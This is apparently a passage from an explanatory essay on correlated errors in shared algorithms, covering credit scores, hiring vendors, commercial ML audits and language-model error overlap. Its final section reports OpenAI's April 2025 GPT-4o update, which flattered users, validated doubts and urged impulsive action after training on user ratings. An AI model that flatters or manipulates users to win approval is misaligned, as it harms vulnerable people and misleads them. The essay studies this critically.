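Better algorithms would remove almost none of the gap in accuracy. The contents of the credit files mattered much more. The score's accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. Accuracy was also lower for people who had seriously defaulted before or had never had a mortgage. Such differences in credit files explained 46% of the gap for minority applicants and 53% for low-income applicants.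 The rest came mainly from people with no record of default, and adding data on payday loans didn't reduce it. Blattner and Nelson suspect that less stable incomes make some people's defaults harder to predict from any data.

### What the noise costs

To estimate the effect on lending, Blattner and Nelson modelled a lender who sees two signals of each applicant's risk. One is the credit score and the other combines everything else, such as the loan's size relative to the home's value. Each signal equals the true risk plus an error that averages to zero. The lender moves noisy signals towards the group's average, as the employer does in Aigner and Cain's theory of statistical discrimination, and approves everyone above a cut-off.

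A lender's accuracy can be judged by comparing the default rates of average borrowers and borderline borrowers, who only just got a loan. If the lender knew nothing about individual risk, both groups would default equally often. Blattner and Nelson identified borderline borrowers using government exams that check whether banks lend in poorer areas. Banks approve more loans shortly before an exam, and if ten extra loans lead to three extra defaults, for example, borderline borrowers have a default rate of 30%. They estimated rates of 6.9% for minority borderline borrowers and 6.3% for others, so there was no clear sign that banks held minority applicants to a stricter standard.

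In the model, the standard deviation of the score's errors was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. Lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of others. Giving both groups equally precise scores would raise approvals of minority applicants by 8 percentage points and close about half of the approval gap. Nearly half of that increase would come from fewer rejections of people whom a lender would have approved had it known their true risk. The disparity in misallocation, meaning loans that go to the wrong people or fail to reach the right ones, would also shrink by up to half.

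Low-income applicants would gain only 0.8 points, partly because more precise scores would also identify people the lender should have rejected. The paper's headline claim that equal precision can remove about half of the disparities for disadvantaged groups therefore fits minority applicants much better than low-income ones.

These estimates assume a simplified market where competing lenders know how noisy each applicant's score is and don't adjust interest rates. The main results cover refinancing rather than home purchases. Still, although the scores' errors average to zero in the model, their unequal variance is enough to keep creditworthy people from getting loans.

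The errors can also perpetuate themselves. Someone who can't get a mortgage can't build a record of mortgage payments, so the next lender also sees a thin file. Later evidence fits this account. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports that the average score of white Americans is 97 points higher than that of black Americans at age 30, and 92 points higher at age 60. But differences in income or wealth could also keep the gap open, and a gap in average scores doesn't show how noisy the scores are.

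Stanford HAI's *How Flawed Data Aggravates Inequality in Credit* (2021) quotes Blattner on one way to get better data: "you could give loans to people and see who pays". Lenders would lose money on some of these loans, but they would get information they could not get from any analysis of their existing files.

An assistant is likely to have the same problem with new users and people who rarely use it, and retraining on the same sparse records won't fix that. Users who get poor recommendations may leave before providing the data that would improve the recommendations. The lender's remedy is harder to apply here, because there is usually no record of when an assistant misjudged what a user wanted. But an assistant can ask users what they want, and they have less reason to mislead it than loan applicants have to mislead a lender.

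### One model or ten

If one bank misjudges a borrower, the borrower can try another, but this helps only if the second bank makes different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 20% of them.

| How the employers decide | Wrongful rejections | People rejected at least once | People rejected by all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent systems | 2,000 | 893 | 0 |
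| A shared verdict for half of the people, independent verdicts for the rest | 2,000 | 546 | 100 |
| One shared model | 2,000 | 200 | 200 |

With independent systems, a qualified person's chance of being rejected by all ten employers is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. With a shared model, it is one in five, because all ten employers get the same result. The correlation between any two employers' errors is 0, 0.5 and 1 in the three rows, but an auditor who checked the employers one at a time would find a 20% error rate for each. The shared model resembles Policy C, except that the single coin toss decides all of one person's applications instead of everybody's outcome.

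Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, point out that a first acceptance is usually worth much more than a second. A mistaken rejection hurts a job applicant far more if it leaves them with no offers than if it leaves them with two instead of three. Spreading the same number of mistakes over more people can therefore do less harm.

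### Cases that every system gets wrong

Toups and colleagues measured how often this happens, using an audit of nine commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The systems recognized spoken commands, emotions in faces or the sentiment of texts. For each of 11 datasets, the researchers counted the items that all three competing systems got wrong. The middle column below shows the product of the three systems' error rates, which is how often all three would fail together if their errors were independent.

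| Dataset | Error rate of the best system | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial emotions (RAFDB) | 28.3% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Sentiment of texts (WAIMAI) | 11.0% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

A customer whose recording the best digit recognizer got wrong would therefore have had little better than a 40% chance that either competitor got it right. (The datasets contain recordings, pictures and texts, not complete histories of individual people, so a customer might succeed by speaking again.)

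Competition and progress helped less with items that every system got wrong than with other items. When one system improved, only about 10% of the improvement was on items that both competitors got wrong, although such items made up 27% of its earlier mistakes. Amazon's system became more accurate on WAIMAI between 2020 and 2021, but the number of items that all three systems got wrong stayed the same. Amazon's system corrected 78 of these items but made new mistakes on 78 others that both competitors already got wrong.

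Some items are harder than others, which would make errors coincide even if the systems had nothing in common. Toups and colleagues found that universal failures were more common for pictures that human annotators disagreed on, but also occurred when nearly all annotators agreed. Difficulty alone would explain the results only if about a quarter of the items were roughly three and a half times as hard as average. The researchers couldn't test whether shared training data was responsible, because the companies disclose too little about their systems.

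Human experts can share errors too. On 656 pictures of skin lesions, two dermatologists agreed more than two diagnostic models did. But for the darkest skin, the models were both wrong on the same picture about 8 percentage points more often than if their errors were independent, and for the lightest skin slightly less often. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. On pictures that both dermatologists diagnosed correctly, the models' errors were almost exactly independent, which suggests that much of the overlap in this case arose because some pictures were harder to diagnose.

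### Correlated errors among language models

Companies can't assume that buying models from different suppliers will give them independent judgments. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

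Among models from 2025 or earlier, those from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If more accurate models still make more similar errors, choosing among today's best models may provide even less variety.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. In one simulation, up to 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job, and each firm used a randomly chosen model. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were independent. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how many were wrongly excluded.

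### Four million job applications

The largest study of shared decisions in real hiring, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. All the employers used one vendor, pymetrics, which had applicants play short games and compared their play with that of current employees. Pymetrics recommended rejecting about 42% of applications.

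Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied for ten, 4% got none. If every application had an independent 42% chance of failing, the figures would be about 3% and 0.02%. This comparison is rough because some positions were harder to get than others, but Bommasani and colleagues accounted for each position's rejection rate and still found many more people with no recommendation than independent failures would produce.

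The vendor used only 555 models for 1,746 positions, so many positions shared a model. Even different models often scored an applicant on the same game results, which stayed on file for 330 days. One unlucky set of results could therefore count against an applicant for almost a year. Each of 939 sampled applicants would have passed at least 52 of the 495 models tested. But to bring the chance of being rejected from every position below 0.1%, applicants would have to try 25 positions similar to those they had applied for, compared with ten if the decisions were independent.

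Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies. The rejections followed the pattern expected if the companies had decided independently. But the researchers had designed the applications to be about equally appealing, which removes most of the differences that would lead several employers to reject the same real person. The contrast is therefore weak evidence that employers without a common vendor judge people independently. The pymetrics data also don't show which rejections were mistakes, because they don't include how well the rejected applicants would have done the job.

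The study also found group differences that cancelled in the average. Across all positions, the vendor recommended black applicants about 90% as often as white ones, which is above the 80% threshold US regulators use to flag possible discrimination. But about 11% of individual positions fell below the threshold for black applicants by a statistically significant margin, and those positions received 26% of their applications. In an article from Stanford University (2026), co-author Percy Liang warns of "a lot of complexity that's covered up by averages", and his colleague Dan Jurafsky says the cause of the disparities is still unknown.

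### Arbitrary decisions at scale

Even if a shared model's rejections are mistaken, it takes a further argument to show that they wrong anybody. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, start with a hiring manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They argue that this does the other applicants no wrong. The rule serves the manager's own aims badly, but an employer doesn't owe it to applicants to pursue its own aims efficiently. (Rejecting people because of their race does wrong them, though not because it is arbitrary.)

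A widely used algorithm can apply an equally senseless rule to a whole industry. Creel and Hellman describe a system that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans but had learned to recognize the word "PORTABLE". Ambulance scanners printed that word on their images, and people with pneumonia often arrived by ambulance. If every employer used a model with a comparable flaw, the same people would lose most of their opportunities for no good reason. Creel and Hellman argue that a harm this large needs a justification, and that an arbitrary rule has none because it doesn't even benefit the employers.

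They want governments to break up dominant vendors but doubt this would be enough, since competitors often train on the same data. Medical algorithms, for example, rely heavily on patients from just three US states. So they also propose making some decisions partly random.

Suppose an employer has 25 interviews to offer. It could interview the 20 highest-scoring applicants and draw the other five at random from the next 25. Everyone ranked from 21st to 45th would have a 20% chance of an interview. If ten employers used the same model but made separate draws, each of these people would have an 89% chance of at least one interview. The people in 21st to 25th place would no longer be guaranteed an interview, and anyone whom the model's flaw had pushed below 45th place would still have no chance of one.

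In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) think the case against shared algorithms is weaker than it looks. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the employers use one algorithm or 90. With a shared algorithm, someone rejected by the first employer can still be hired by another, because the first employer's second choice becomes the next employer's first choice. They also doubt that spreading interviews more widely would achieve much, because an interview that doesn't lead to a job is usually worth little.

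Kim and colleagues' simulations support part of this argument. When each of 30 firms could hire only one person, the applicants who found jobs got ones they preferred if all the firms used the same model. The most highly rated applicants received several offers and could choose among them. Sharing a model also reduced the advantage that people who sent many applications had over those who could send only a few.

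Hedden and Raghavan object to lotteries because fairness may not require giving everyone a chance. Applicants aren't equally qualified, and perhaps the best-qualified should get the jobs. Even if chances ought to be proportional to merit, a guaranteed outcome can come closer to that ideal than a lottery. If two people ought to have chances of 90% and 10%, giving the first person the job is closer than tossing a coin.

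They do accept that a single algorithm gives up the wisdom of crowds, so using different algorithms can direct more of the jobs to the best candidates. Combining the algorithms into one could do as well or better, if the companies that own them agreed to cooperate.

Their strongest objection depends on a fixed number of jobs. When a speech recognizer fails on one customer's speech, no other customer benefits. Most assistants can likewise serve one user well without serving another badly. In these cases, systems with different errors can leave fewer people without a system that works for them, provided that people can find the right one and switch to it. Randomizing is also less attractive here, since a random diagnosis or answer would usually be worse than the model's best guess.

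### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it had made the model too eager to please. The update biased the chatbot's behaviour in the same direction for users generally, so the episode is evidence only about the limits of average metrics, not about whether errors that cancel on average do harm.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a chatbot that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial when tested separately, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

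Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test comparing ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use among a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. No pre-launch test specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the users' positive response over the testers' impressions, which it now calls the wrong decision.

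The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Because all users shared the same error, a single correction reached everyone. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter account, puts weekly users at 500 million and concedes that one default personality can't suit them all. Neither account estimates how many people the update harmed.

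OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to hold back a model that behaves badly even if its A/B test results are good. Breaking down the ratings by user might not have been enough to reveal the problem. Someone who wants encouragement to do something rash may give a thumbs-up for getting it, as the vulnerable users did in Williams and colleagues' simulation, and that rating would count as a success for that user as well as in the average.
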